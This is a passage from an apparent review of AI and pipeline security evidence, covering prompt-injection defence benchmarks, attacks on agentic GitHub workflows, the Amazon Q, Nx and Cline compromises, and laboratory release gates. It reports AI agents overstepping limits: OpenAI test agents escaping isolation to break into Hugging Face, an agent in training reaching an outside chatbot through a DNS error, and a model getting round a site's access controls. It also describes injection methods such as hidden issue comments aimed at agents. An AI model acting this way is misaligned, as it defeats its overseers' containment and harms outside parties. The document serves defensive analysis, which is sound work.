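A defence against prompt injection can block every attack by making the agent refuse everything, so a useful experiment counts completed tasks as well as blocked attacks. *CT0* (2026) did this with AgentDojo, a public test suite in which agents use simulated tools. An agent without a guard completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks and obeyed the attacker in 16 of 64 attacked runs. One guard reduced successful attacks to 4 but also reduced completed tasks to 13. Another reduced successful attacks to 2, and the agent still completed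 22 tasks.

With so few runs, the difference between 4 and 2 successful attacks could easily be chance, but the difference between 13 and 22 completed tasks probably isn't. A shop that measured only blocked attacks would rate the two guards about equally and later find that the first one left many honest customers without help.

A third guard, a filter that matches fixed patterns of text, blocked all 64 attacks. But agents using it completed only 18 of the 64 tasks under attack, compared with 42 without a guard. The experiment also used just two kinds of attack, both fixed in advance, which is the easiest situation for such a filter.

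Defences tested only on fixed sets of attacks look stronger than they are against attackers who adapt. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference for ten defences, five models and six groups of tasks, using an automated attacker that could see only whether its attempts worked. On an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, five defences stopped nearly all the fixed attacks, but only one of them, Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may use, remained effective when the attacks adapted. PIGuard, a filter designed to recognise injected instructions, blocked every fixed attack but let 28% of the adaptive attacks succeed.

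Across the experiment, most defences either made the agent much less useful or left it insecure. Some protected against adaptive attacks, especially defences that limit what the agent may do and don't depend on recognising malicious text. This supports the shop's decision to keep its refund rules in ordinary code, though nobody has tested those rules.

Attacks also succeeded far more often when the user named no action and told the agent to do whatever a message or document required. An employee's request to "deal with this email" is therefore easier for an attacker to exploit than a request for the status of a particular order. The shop can design for this by giving the assistant a short list of specific jobs, such as checking a refund's status, and having it refuse open-ended instructions found in documents.

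The risk is also greater when attackers know more than an outsider would. Ma and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers who knew the defence in full and had the model's weights succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences. A company buying a guard should therefore ask the vendor whether the testers could change their attacks after seeing the results, and how many ordinary tasks the product still completed.

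### People and programs as attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 leading models. They succeeded 8,648 times (3.2%). Every model was misled at least sometimes, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though developers have since released newer models. Some approaches worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so changing supplier would not necessarily stop them.

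These figures aren't comparable with the 28% from the automated attacker. The contest counted every attempt, including the entrants' early failures, while Ma and colleagues scored attacks that a program had already refined. The models, tasks and defences also differed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) comes closer to a direct comparison of human and automated attacks, because it includes both a human contest and automated attacks, with tasks from AgentDojo. But an entrant's attack counted only if the agent also finished the user's task, while an automated attack only had to achieve the attacker's goal. The contest also rewarded brevity, paying 200 dollars for the shortest successful attack on each challenge. A fair comparison would give people and programs the same targets, the same definition of success and the same budget.

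Practical differences between automated attacks and human contests can guide the choice between them. Ma and colleagues point out that attacks developed with human help are hard to repeat and to run on a large scale. A team can run an automated attacker against every release under identical conditions and compare this month's result with last month's. Contests draw on hundreds of people with different ideas. A small shop could run the automated attacks itself before each release and pay for human testers when it gives its assistant a new ability, such as changing a customer's bank details.

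### Language models as reviewers and repairers

Many teams would like a language model to look for flaws in each change and perhaps fix them, but research so far gives no general figure for how reliably models do this. In *LLMs in DevSecOps*, Chitraju and Pritom (2026) reviewed 21 studies of language models in security work, published between 2024 and June 2026, and sorted them by the stage of software delivery they addressed. (DevSecOps means building security into development and operations.) They declined to rank the results because the studies used such different tasks, data and measures.

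SAN2PATCH, which uses a language model to explore several lines of reasoning before writing a fix, repaired 79.5% of the flaws in its own evaluation. That would save engineers a good deal of work, but about one fix in five failed, so automated fixes should go through the same tests and human approval as any other change.

The review reports that models built for step-by-step reasoning did better than others at security code review, and that a model trained specifically to find flaws could outperform a general one that was only prompted. Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks and open-source code. One study in the review found duplicates, wrong labels and leaked answers in the datasets researchers use to test flaw detection. A model that has seen the answers in training will score better on such a dataset than on a company's private code.

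In the largest test at a working company, a system called LogSage analysed about 1.07 million pipeline runs at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, to find out why builds failed. More than 98% of the causes it gave were correct. Finding a security flaw is a different task because the flaw may be in code that passes every test, with no failed build or error log to start from.

The studies cover the stages of the pipeline unevenly:

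| Stage | Studies | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 3 | Drafting threat models |
| Code | 4 | Repairing flaws |
| Test | 5 | Detecting and confirming flaws |
| Review | 3 | Examining changes and pipeline settings |
| Deploy | 2 | Diagnosing failed pipeline runs |
| Monitor | 4 | Spotting unusual events in logs |

In their review of research on language models, Chitraju and Pritom found almost nothing on checking dependencies and provenance, managing secrets such as passwords and keys, or reviewing the files that configure servers. A team that asks a language model whether a commit exposes a password, or whether a package comes from the right publisher, is relying on an ability that the reviewed studies hardly tested. The team has less need of a language model to verify the publisher, because a signature check gives an exact answer. The review covers only language models, so its lack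 of findings on provenance is not evidence against signature checks.

Research on letting agents decide when to release software is weaker still. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes agents that judge canary releases and roll them back, and reports faster delivery and fewer failures for one web service. But it describes these results as "production-like but anonymized/simulated", so they illustrate the proposal more than they test it. The paper sensibly proposes giving agents more freedom in stages, the last of which requires at least 100 deployments without breaking a rule. By the rule of three, an agent that broke a rule in 3% of deployments would still have about a 5% chance of meeting that requirement.

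### The price of defences when nobody attacks

Defences can make a model slower or less accurate on ordinary inputs. In their SecMLOps paper, Zhang and colleagues measured this on an example system that detects pedestrians in street images from German cities. They combined several defences, including training on deliberately altered images and stopping training early, and tested the result on 500 images. The table gives the share of pedestrians missed, averaged over several detector settings.

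| Condition | Without defences | With defences |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Poisoned training labels | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| Images altered by a quick method | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| Images altered by a more careful method | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Images altered by both methods | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences lowered the miss rate by 20.7 percentage points on images with the quick alteration, but on clean images they caused the system to miss about 1.5 more pedestrians in every hundred. Whether they reduce total misses depends on how common attacks are. If a share q of images carries the quick alteration, total misses fall only when 20.7q is greater than 1.5(1 − q), which means q above about 7%. Few cars will meet altered images that often. A manufacturer might still choose the defences because an attacker could pick the most dangerous moment, but it would be accepting more ordinary misses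 in return for protection against rare deliberate ones.

The defended system was also slower, taking 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39 on a powerful data-centre chip. Training took longer with stronger defences. Without defences, the model settled after 290 passes through the training data, with a miss rate of 11.3%. At the strongest setting, it needed 450 passes and its miss rate was about twice as high, at 23.7%.

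Early stopping and training on altered images together sometimes did as well as the whole combination of defences, or better. A team with little time could start with those two and add others only if its own tests showed a gain. The experiment tested only the technical defences. The paper's framework also includes staff roles, regular audits and incident plans, and comparing miss rates can't show whether those are worth their cost.

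### From the laboratory to a company's pipeline

Most of these experiments test one defence at a time, while companies run several together. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. If both filters look for the same suspicious wording, they may miss the same attacks, and up to 10% could get past both. Testing each filter separately can't show whether the combined miss rate is closer to 1% or 10%.

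Researchers also choose how many attacks to include in their tests. Malicious files made up about 9% of Qin and colleagues' collection, and it would be very unusual for a quarter or more of a company's downloads in a year to be malicious. The error rates apply to a company only if its files resemble the test files, and the share of alarms that are real depends on how often attackers target the company, which most companies don't know.

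Experimenters also set up the check correctly and read every result. A company may install the scanner on its main pipeline but forget an old server where someone still loads models by hand. After nine false alarms in a week, an engineer facing a deadline may override the tenth alarm even though it is real. None of the trials of file scanners or guards measured how staff respond to alarms over months of ordinary work.

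Finally, a simulation doesn't measure how much money blocking an attack saves. When a guard reduces successful attacks from 16 to 2 in 64 runs, the remaining two might expose a customer's address or only produce a rude reply. The shop would need its own records of refunds, complaints and staff time to work out whether the guard saved more money than it cost.

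## Evidence from public repositories and reported incidents

Public repositories on Hugging Face and GitHub show some of what working teams do. Researchers have scanned both sites for risky file formats, missing tests and AI agents with too much access.

### Model files that can run code

*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) examined 22,834 model files on Hugging Face and classed 59% as having unsafe formats. In March 2025, Kellas, Li and colleagues found in *PickleBall* that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month contained pickle files, compared with the 9.3% Qin and colleagues found among newer repositories.

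The fall is less steep than these figures suggest, because the studies counted different things. The first study counted individual files, and its unsafe formats included NumPy and ONNX as well as pickle. Kellas and colleagues counted popular repositories of any age, while Qin and colleagues counted only new ones. New models seem to use pickle much less, but many old ones are still in use. In March 2025, 29 of the 100 most downloaded models were available only as pickle files.

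*PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites figures showing that people downloaded repositories containing pickle files 2.1 billion times a month in early 2025, up from 500 million two years earlier. About 1.7 billion of those monthly downloads were from repositories that also offered the safer safetensors format, so many users may never have opened the pickle version. The other 400 million or so were from repositories that offered only pickle files.

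Few of these files are malicious, but a team can't always tell which ones from the site's warnings. Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 (about 7%) of the 9,544 pickle files that Qin and colleagues identified. A pipeline that relies on the site's scan would have to block those 685 files.

PyTorch's restricted loader offers better protection, but some projects have turned it off. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained a model the loader would reject. Flair, a text-analysis library, disables the loader in its own code so that its models will load. The shop's pipeline searches every change for `weights_only=False`, but it would miss this case because no shop employee wrote that code, so the search should cover installed packages too.

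### Signatures and records of origin

The evidence on signing is old and indirect. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. A signed commit helps show who changed a repository, whereas model signing protects the model file itself. The count also predates Google's announcement of the first stable version of its model-signing software by about two years, so it can't show how many developers sign their models now.

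If signed models are still nearly that rare, a gate that requires a signature will reject almost every model the shop might want to download. The shop could instead record the hash of the copy it examined, which would reveal a later substitution but not who made the first copy.

Records of what went into a model are also often incomplete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the public descriptions of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. Only 7.1% of the descriptions listed training datasets, and 29.6% named the base model the developer started from. Many of the models are probably abandoned experiments, since only 7.7% had even one "like", and the models that companies choose may have better records. But a pipeline that generates an AI bill of materials from these descriptions will often leave the training data blank, and an engineer will have to ask the developer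 or do without the information.

### Tests that exist and tests that run

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public code of 157 agent projects on GitHub, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks).

| What the repository contained | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 | 60.5% |
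| Evaluations, benchmarks or red-team scenarios | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests for prompt injection and similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

At least 143 of the projects had an approval or authorisation control, so most teams had built one that an attacker might try to bypass with prompt injection. Very few had published a test of whether such an attack would work.

The researchers recorded which files existed, without establishing whether a pipeline ran them. So at most about half of these projects could run evaluations in CI from their public code, and the real share may be much lower. An evaluation script that an engineer last ran in March won't catch a fault that somebody introduces in October. (Some teams may also keep their evaluations private, partly to stop models from training on the answers.)

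Even ordinary tests rarely cover prompts, which appeared in only about 1% of the tests examined in *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025). A team can rewrite its assistant's system prompt and see every test pass because none of the tests used that prompt.

In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at ten widely used agents and identified the code that depends on a model's output, such as code that reads a request to use a tool and allows or blocks it. The projects' own tests ran an average of 44% of those lines, ranging from 5% to 93%. A test can run a faulty line and still pass, so the researchers also planted small faults in this code. The tests detected about a third of them.

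For the shop, this is the code between the model's request for a refund and the refund function. An engineer can test it by feeding in saved model replies, including malformed ones, instead of calling a model. Xiong and colleagues found that such tests take work to set up because the rest of the agent has to be in a realistic state. Their automated test writer handled some of this work and found 122 bugs in current versions of the agents, 88 of them previously unknown, but it detected only 43 of 250 past bugs in the projects.

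### AI agents with access to the pipeline

Many teams now run agents inside the pipeline. With GitHub Agentic Workflows, for example, a team can describe a task in plain language and have an agent carry it out on a schedule or whenever somebody files an issue (a public bug report or request). *GH-AWTrace* (Khelifi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 25,014 of these workflows in 5,051 public repositories by September 2026. An earlier search, described in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues, 2026), had found 4,533 in 1,528 repositories. The growth is probably real but smaller than it looks, because the later search also included forks (copies of other projects).

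In a sample from the earlier search, only 9.4% of the instruction files addressed prompt injection. This figure is a poor measure of how many workflows are safe, because the researchers read only the instructions, and a team can restrict an agent's permissions in separate settings. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* that telling a model to ignore malicious instructions is weak protection, because the same model reads both the warning and the attack.

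Wang and colleagues scanned 13,392 workflows that used AI components and found 881 with a route from an outsider's text to an agent with power over the project. In 362 of these, an effective guard blocked outsiders, usually by checking who had triggered the agent. The researchers reviewed the other 519 by hand and judged 496 exploitable, or 3.7% of all the workflows scanned. They based this judgement on reading the code and didn't attack the projects, but maintainers accepted or fixed 24 of the cases they reported.

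Most of the effective guards came with the reusable component. The component supplied one in 335 workflows, while the project's own team had added one in only 56, and some workflows had both. A safe default therefore protects many teams that would not have thought of the problem. But only 21 of 1,033 components had a setting to control who could trigger them. That share slightly understates how common the setting is, because 301 of the components did not use a language model.

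Of the 496 exploitable workflows, 391 allowed changes on GitHub, such as adding a label or editing an issue, and 307 allowed commands or other tools to run. Running a command can do more harm than adding a wrong label because it might expose a password. These figures cover only exploitable workflows, so they don't show how often teams in general give agents broad permissions.

GitHub's design encourages broad permissions. *Granite* (2025) explains that GitHub grants permissions to a whole job, so every step receives permissions that perhaps only one step needs. If a team lists no permissions, the job gets the repository's defaults, which can include the right to change most things. This problem predates AI agents. In March 2025, attackers compromised tj-actions/changed-files, a component that contained no AI. The compromised component could use any permission of the jobs that included it.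 Running an agent in its own job, as the shop does, reduces the risk.

### How often strangers try

Attackers do not seem to be using most of these openings. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, comments and pull requests (proposed code changes) for text hidden from people but readable by AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted the agents that projects use to sort issues, review changes or run builds. About one in five named the agent's real tools or output fields, which suggests the attacker had studied that project.

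Much more of the hidden text was harmless. Two-thirds of the 2,281 messages to AI agents came from projects coordinating their own agents, for instance by noting that one agent had claimed a task. But hidden notes that record an approval or a skipped check create a risk, because anyone allowed to comment could write a similar one. The researchers found 47 such notes in ten projects. A release gate should read approvals from a record that only authorised staff can change.

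The count of 43 is a minimum because the search covered only hidden text and its data on comments were incomplete. The count also doesn't measure how many attacks succeeded. When the researchers replayed the 43 attacks on five models, 19% worked on one small, fast model. None worked after the researchers removed the hidden comments, as expected, since the comments contained the attacks.

Nakibly and Babo also tried a simpler search, matching 3,721 suspicious phrases against a month of GitHub text. After they removed messages from review tools and repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Many came from people discussing prompt injection or reporting flaws. A team that uses a phrase filter on its bug reports could therefore block people who are trying to report flaws.

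### Do careful projects have fewer flaws?

In *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (2023), Zahan, Shohan and colleagues studied packages from npm and PyPI, the main public collections of JavaScript and Python software. They compared each package's reported vulnerabilities with its score on an automated checklist of security practices, such as reviewing code and protecting the main branch from unapproved changes. Packages with higher overall scores had more reported vulnerabilities. The practices explained only 9–12% of the variation in the number of reports.

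Code review can be correlated with more reported vulnerabilities without causing them. Popular packages attract more researchers looking for flaws, and their maintainers can also afford better security. A project may tighten its practices because someone has just found a serious flaw. A project that makes flaws easy to report will probably receive more reports.

The same difficulty affects AI projects. Wang and colleagues selected 187 of their newly discovered flaws for disclosure, but 102 of the affected repositories had no private channel for reporting them. A public vulnerability database could make those projects look safer than one that publishes a contact address and fixes what people report. It would be better to have the same testers examine every project with the same method, or to compare projects before and after a change they didn't choose, such as a new default in a shared component.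 Other changes could coincide with the new default, but the comparison would no longer be biased by careful teams choosing careful practices.

### Three compromised products

Repository scans find weaknesses, and incident reports show how attackers have used some of them. In the three cases below, attackers reached a product through its build pipeline.

**Amazon Q, July 2025.** Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant, and its extension for a popular code editor had almost a million installations. On 13 July, an outsider added a prompt to the extension's source code that told the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Nobody spotted the prompt before Amazon released the altered version on 17 July. Amazon learned about the problem from researchers on 23 July and then issued a clean version. The company said that no customer resources were affected, so the number of installations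 measures only exposure. According to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error had prevented the harmful code from running, and the outsider had gained access through a token in the build configuration that had more permissions than it should have had.

On 21 August 2025, the maintainers of Nx, a widely used tool for building JavaScript software, added a workflow that handled text from pull requests unsafely. They removed it from the main branch after a public warning, but attackers could still reach it through an older branch. On 26 August, the attackers used a stolen publishing token to release malicious versions of Nx, which stayed online for several hours. The malware collected passwords and keys from developers' computers, using any AI coding assistants it found there to help search. GitGuardian, a security company, counted 2,349 different secrets among the stolen data. Attackers later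 used stolen credentials to make thousands of private repositories public.

**Cline, February 2026.** The developers of Cline, another AI coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort new issues. On 1 January, the security researcher Adnan Khan privately reported that a stranger could hijack this agent by filing an issue. He received no answer and published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day but failed to revoke one of its publishing tokens. On 17 February, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a separate AI agent, OpenClaw, without the user's consent. Developers downloaded it about 4,000 times in eight hours. Wang and colleagues, citing the security firm Snyk, describe the underlying flaw as a chain that ran from prompt injection to tampering with stored build files, and from there to the release workflow.

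ETSI adopted EN 304 223 after the first two incidents, but its April 2025 specification contained nearly the same provisions. The table shows how far those provisions would have applied.

| Incident | Missing checks | Coverage in EN 304 223 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q | Narrow permissions for the build token; effective review of the change | Covered: Developers shall secure access to their pipelines and test before release |
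| Nx | Safe handling of outsiders' text; no publishing token within reach of that job | Not covered: Nx is a build tool, not an AI system |
| Cline | Limits on who could trigger the agent; separation from releases; complete revocation of tokens | Mostly covered: firms shall limit an AI system's permissions and publish a policy for vulnerability reports |

Security requirements that covered these failures might not have prevented them. A firm can publish a policy for vulnerability reports and still leave one unanswered for five weeks. Amazon could have tested the altered extension thoroughly and found nothing wrong, because the harmful code failed to run. A standard written for AI also has limited reach. In the Nx case, EN 304 223 would have placed supply-chain duties on a firm building an AI product with Nx, but not on the team that made the mistake.

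In all three cases, a job that handled outsiders' contributions gave attackers a way to reach a credential that could change or publish the product. The shop's rule against giving such jobs valuable credentials would have blocked that route. A lock file that pinned an earlier version would also have protected many of Nx's users.

### Hindsight and attacks that failed

Ranking checks by how many past incidents each would have prevented would count some incidents several times, because more than one check could have stopped the same attack. Cline's developers, for example, had at least four chances to avoid the outcome: restricting who could trigger the agent, keeping its job separate from releases, answering the researcher, and revoking the right token. An investigator who cares most about permissions will call this a permissions failure, while one who sells token-management software may call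 it a token failure, and both would be right.

The ranking also leaves out projects that lacked a check and had no known harm. If Wang and colleagues are right, hundreds of workflows had openings of this general kind, and 153 of the 496 cases were already public but unfixed. Measuring how much a check reduces the risk would require counting the attacks on projects with and without it, and how many succeeded in each group.

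Successful defences are rarely made public. In one run in the *GH-AWTrace* collection, a security filter stopped an agent from reading an issue, and the agent reported that it could not finish its task. The filter may have prevented an attack or blocked a harmless issue from an unfamiliar user. GitHub deletes the logs of public workflows after at most 90 days, so most such evidence soon disappears. The shop should record what its own checks block and have someone examine a sample, because otherwise it will learn only from the attacks that get through.

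The 3.7% figure cannot be used to estimate the rate for private companies' pipelines, which are harder still to observe. These may be more secure than public ones because companies can pay security staff, or less secure because outsiders cannot point out mistakes. Public projects also receive text from anyone with an account, whereas a company's internal agent may read only what employees write.

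### Would basic precautions have been enough?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, has argued that long-established precautions could have stopped them. In September, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) wrote in *EFF to Lawmakers* that practices such as stronger sandboxing (isolating a program from other systems) and monitoring could have "mitigated or prevented" the incident. In November, McKinney and Python (2026) went further in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework*, writing that this and other breaches during AI tests probably would not have happened if the companies had followed basic security protocols.

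The claim about sandboxing is true in one sense, because an agent with no working connection to the outside world cannot break into another company's computers. But OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents, and the isolation failed. METR, the evaluator that investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. The EFF's argument depends on why the isolation failed. Leaving an ordinary network connection open would have been a basic mistake, but if the agents found a flaw that a competent security team would have missed, containing them would have taken more than basic precautions.

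The evidence on monitoring supports the September claim better than the November one. McKinney and Python say that developers discovered most of the incidents long afterwards because they monitored their tests poorly. Better monitoring would have shortened the attacks and limited the damage. It would have prevented a break-in only if it had detected the preparations and a person or an automatic control had stopped the agents in time.

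The EFF's general argument fits the three pipeline compromises more closely. Security engineers were recommending narrow permissions, separate jobs and quick revocation of exposed credentials long before pipelines included language models. The Cline flaw involved prompt injection, which is newer, but the older precautions could have kept the hijacked agent away from the release process. However, those precautions have to be applied everywhere, including to the old branch that Nx's maintainers overlooked and the token that Cline failed to revoke.

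## Company practice: surveys, self-reports and audits of promises

Most companies keep their code and pipelines private, so repository scans miss them. Researchers have to ask these companies how they protect AI systems, or compare what the companies publish with what they promised.

### What British businesses report

The UK government added a section on AI to the latest round of its annual cyber security survey, which covered a representative sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) reports that 21% had adopted some AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Among the businesses in these three groups, 24% had security practices or processes to manage the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to.

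The 24% figure somewhat understates how common AI security practices are among adopters, because it includes firms that were only considering AI and had nothing to protect yet. Businesses with such practices make up about 7.4% of all businesses (31% × 24%). Even if all of them had already adopted AI tools, they would be only about 35% of adopters (7.4 divided by 21). At least about 65% of businesses using AI therefore reported no security practice for it.

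A "yes" could also cover very different practices, from an office telling its staff not to paste customer records into a chatbot to a bank running its own red team. Most of these businesses probably use AI tools without building any, so the survey can't show how many engineering teams have a release gate.

Companies that sell AI security also run surveys, and a finding that most firms lack protection helps their sales. The number of these companies is growing. The UK government's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* cites one count of 66 AI security providers in 2025 and another of 111 in 2026. DSIT also has an interest in the answers, because it wrote the UK Code and wants firms to follow it, but it publishes its sample sizes and questions and doesn't sell a remedy.

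### Small firms and the cost of precautions

Many provisions in EN 304 223 assume that a firm already has ordinary security in place, which small firms often lack. The survey's smallest category is micro businesses, which have fewer than ten employees.

| Practice | Micro | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal policy on cyber security risks | 31% | 52% | 75% | 89% |
| Continuity plan that covers cyber security | 29% | 44% | 73% | 85% |
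| Formal review of immediate suppliers' risks | 12% | 22% | 30% | 48% |
| Formal review of the wider supply chain | 5% | 10% | 13% | 24% |

The row on immediate suppliers matters most for a company that rents its model. Only 29% of all businesses had a list of their critical assets, the starting point for an AI bill of materials. Among small businesses, 64% had an outside cyber security provider, as did 44% of micro businesses, so a provider that added AI checks to its usual service could reach firms that would never read a standard.

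Voluntary practice can also decline. The share of small businesses that had carried out a cyber security risk assessment fell from 48% to 41% in a year, and the share with a formal policy fell from 59% to 52%. DSIT describes this as a return to the levels of two years earlier.

The reported cost of breaches gives small firms little reason to spend more. Among businesses that had identified a breach or attack, the median cost of the most disruptive one was £0, and 95% of them put it at £4,000 or less. The refund shop's approval queue, at 60 euros a day, would cost about 22,000 euros a year, so an owner who looked only at these numbers would get rid of it.

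That would be a mistake for this shop. Phishing accounts for most of the breaches in the survey, and few victims had software that could pay out money by itself. DSIT also warns that very expensive incidents are rare and hard to measure in a survey of this size. Firms estimate their own costs, so they can leave out their customers' losses. If an assistant reveals a customer's address, the shop may record a cost of £0.

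Customer pressure seems to motivate firms more than fear of attack. Cyber Essentials is a voluntary UK certificate for basic security controls. In one year, the share of businesses that said they held it rose from 3% to 5%, and among large businesses it rose from 21% to 35%. Interviewees mentioned clients who had asked for it and insurers who charged more without it. Over the same year, the share of large businesses that required suppliers to hold some certificate or accreditation rose from 21% to 41%. Among businesses of all sizes, the share was 11%, so a small software company can still find many customers that don't require one.

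Even customers who ask about security may buy a product that falls short. One medium-sized business told the researchers it had pointed out that a new customer database lacked multi-factor authentication, but bought it anyway. An interviewee at a large travel company wanted the government to set a standard framework for AI. The UK Code had been published at least six months earlier, so the interviewee either hadn't heard of it or wanted something firmer.

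### OpenAI's account of its own gates

The largest laboratories have far more money and staff for this work, and some describe it in public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages, which are research, use by staff, and release. A model moves to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). If the evidence is insufficient, the company may stop training or withhold the release.

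| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Checks before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring | Tests of alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and of how easily monitors can follow it; replays of past coding sessions |
| Staff use | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, filters and monitoring | More safety tests; automated attacks; a review of alerts from staff use; outside testers for the most capable models |
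| Release | Customers' own tasks and systems | Alignment, filters and investigations after the event | None, but monitoring continues |

Staff use is somewhat like the shop's canary release, but the shop's assistant can overpay a few customers, whereas a laboratory's new model gets access to the source code and systems the laboratory uses to build and control its models. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk.

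The first stage exists because a check before release can come too late. OpenAI attributes most of the July break-in at Hugging Face to a research model the company had no plans to release. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has its strongest models attack that isolation to look for gaps.

The isolation failed again on 20 September. An agent in training exploited a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

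OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That would have helped little in September if people spent most of the delay deciding what to do. A job now also stops automatically, without waiting for a person to decide, but only if the monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

### Who can refuse a release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives managers more discretion than the shop's pipeline, where nobody may override the block on a forbidden payment. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

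Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with the nonprofit's control of OpenAI, quotes court testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had asked for more information on many other occasions. Court testimony is stronger evidence than a company's blog post, but this testimony exists only because of a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman. The two requests show that the committee sometimes intervenes, but judging whether it does so often enough would require knowing about the models it let through.

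In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model "Critical" for cybersecurity for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development.

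OpenAI was changing the framework at about the same time. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the rewrite followed signs that Astra was nearing the Critical threshold, and that new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead. The company may well have made its rules stricter, and the overhead suggests that it was putting resources into them. But a firm that sets its own threshold can tighten or loosen it just as a product approaches it.

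Some of OpenAI's practices now correspond to legal requirements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices fit requirements in California and the EU, including the EU's code for general-purpose models. The framework's systemic risk process applies to released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might circumvent oversight. Many of the controls on research therefore depend on the company's own policy.

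### Safety cases

A gate usually checks a list of test results. A safety case instead sets out an argument that a system is safe enough, with evidence for each step. For example, the shop might claim that its assistant can't pay out more than 5,000 euros a day without an employee's approval. It would support the claim with the refund function's code and test results, and state the assumption that no other program has the key to the payment system. A reviewer who found a second program with the key could reject the argument, even though every test had passed.

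OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argued that laboratories should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a goal OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The company conceded that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted. It was still working on a framework to codify the practice, so its safety cases are better understood as a goal than as a check already in operation.

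### What self-reports leave out

Readers cannot judge a company's gates from an accurate description alone. They also need to know how many models failed a review, how often managers rejected the advice they received, and which problems the monitors missed, though the company itself may not know about those problems.

OpenAI publishes some failures. It says it investigates every breach of a safeguard, whether or not anyone was harmed, and discloses breaches where possible and appropriate. Any employee can propose an incident for publication, and the Safety Advisory Group decides if colleagues disagree. In one published case, a model in training got around the access controls of a government statistics site to obtain data. Few companies would want to publish that, which makes the account more credible. But the company still decides what to publish, and a high count of incidents may only reflect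 openness, as with reported vulnerabilities in software packages.

### What frontier safety policies have in common

Many AI companies have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out how the company will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) checked published policies for nine elements. It found 12 policies by December 2025, so at least eight of the 20 companies had not published one that METR counted.

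| Element | Policies that include it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 of 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

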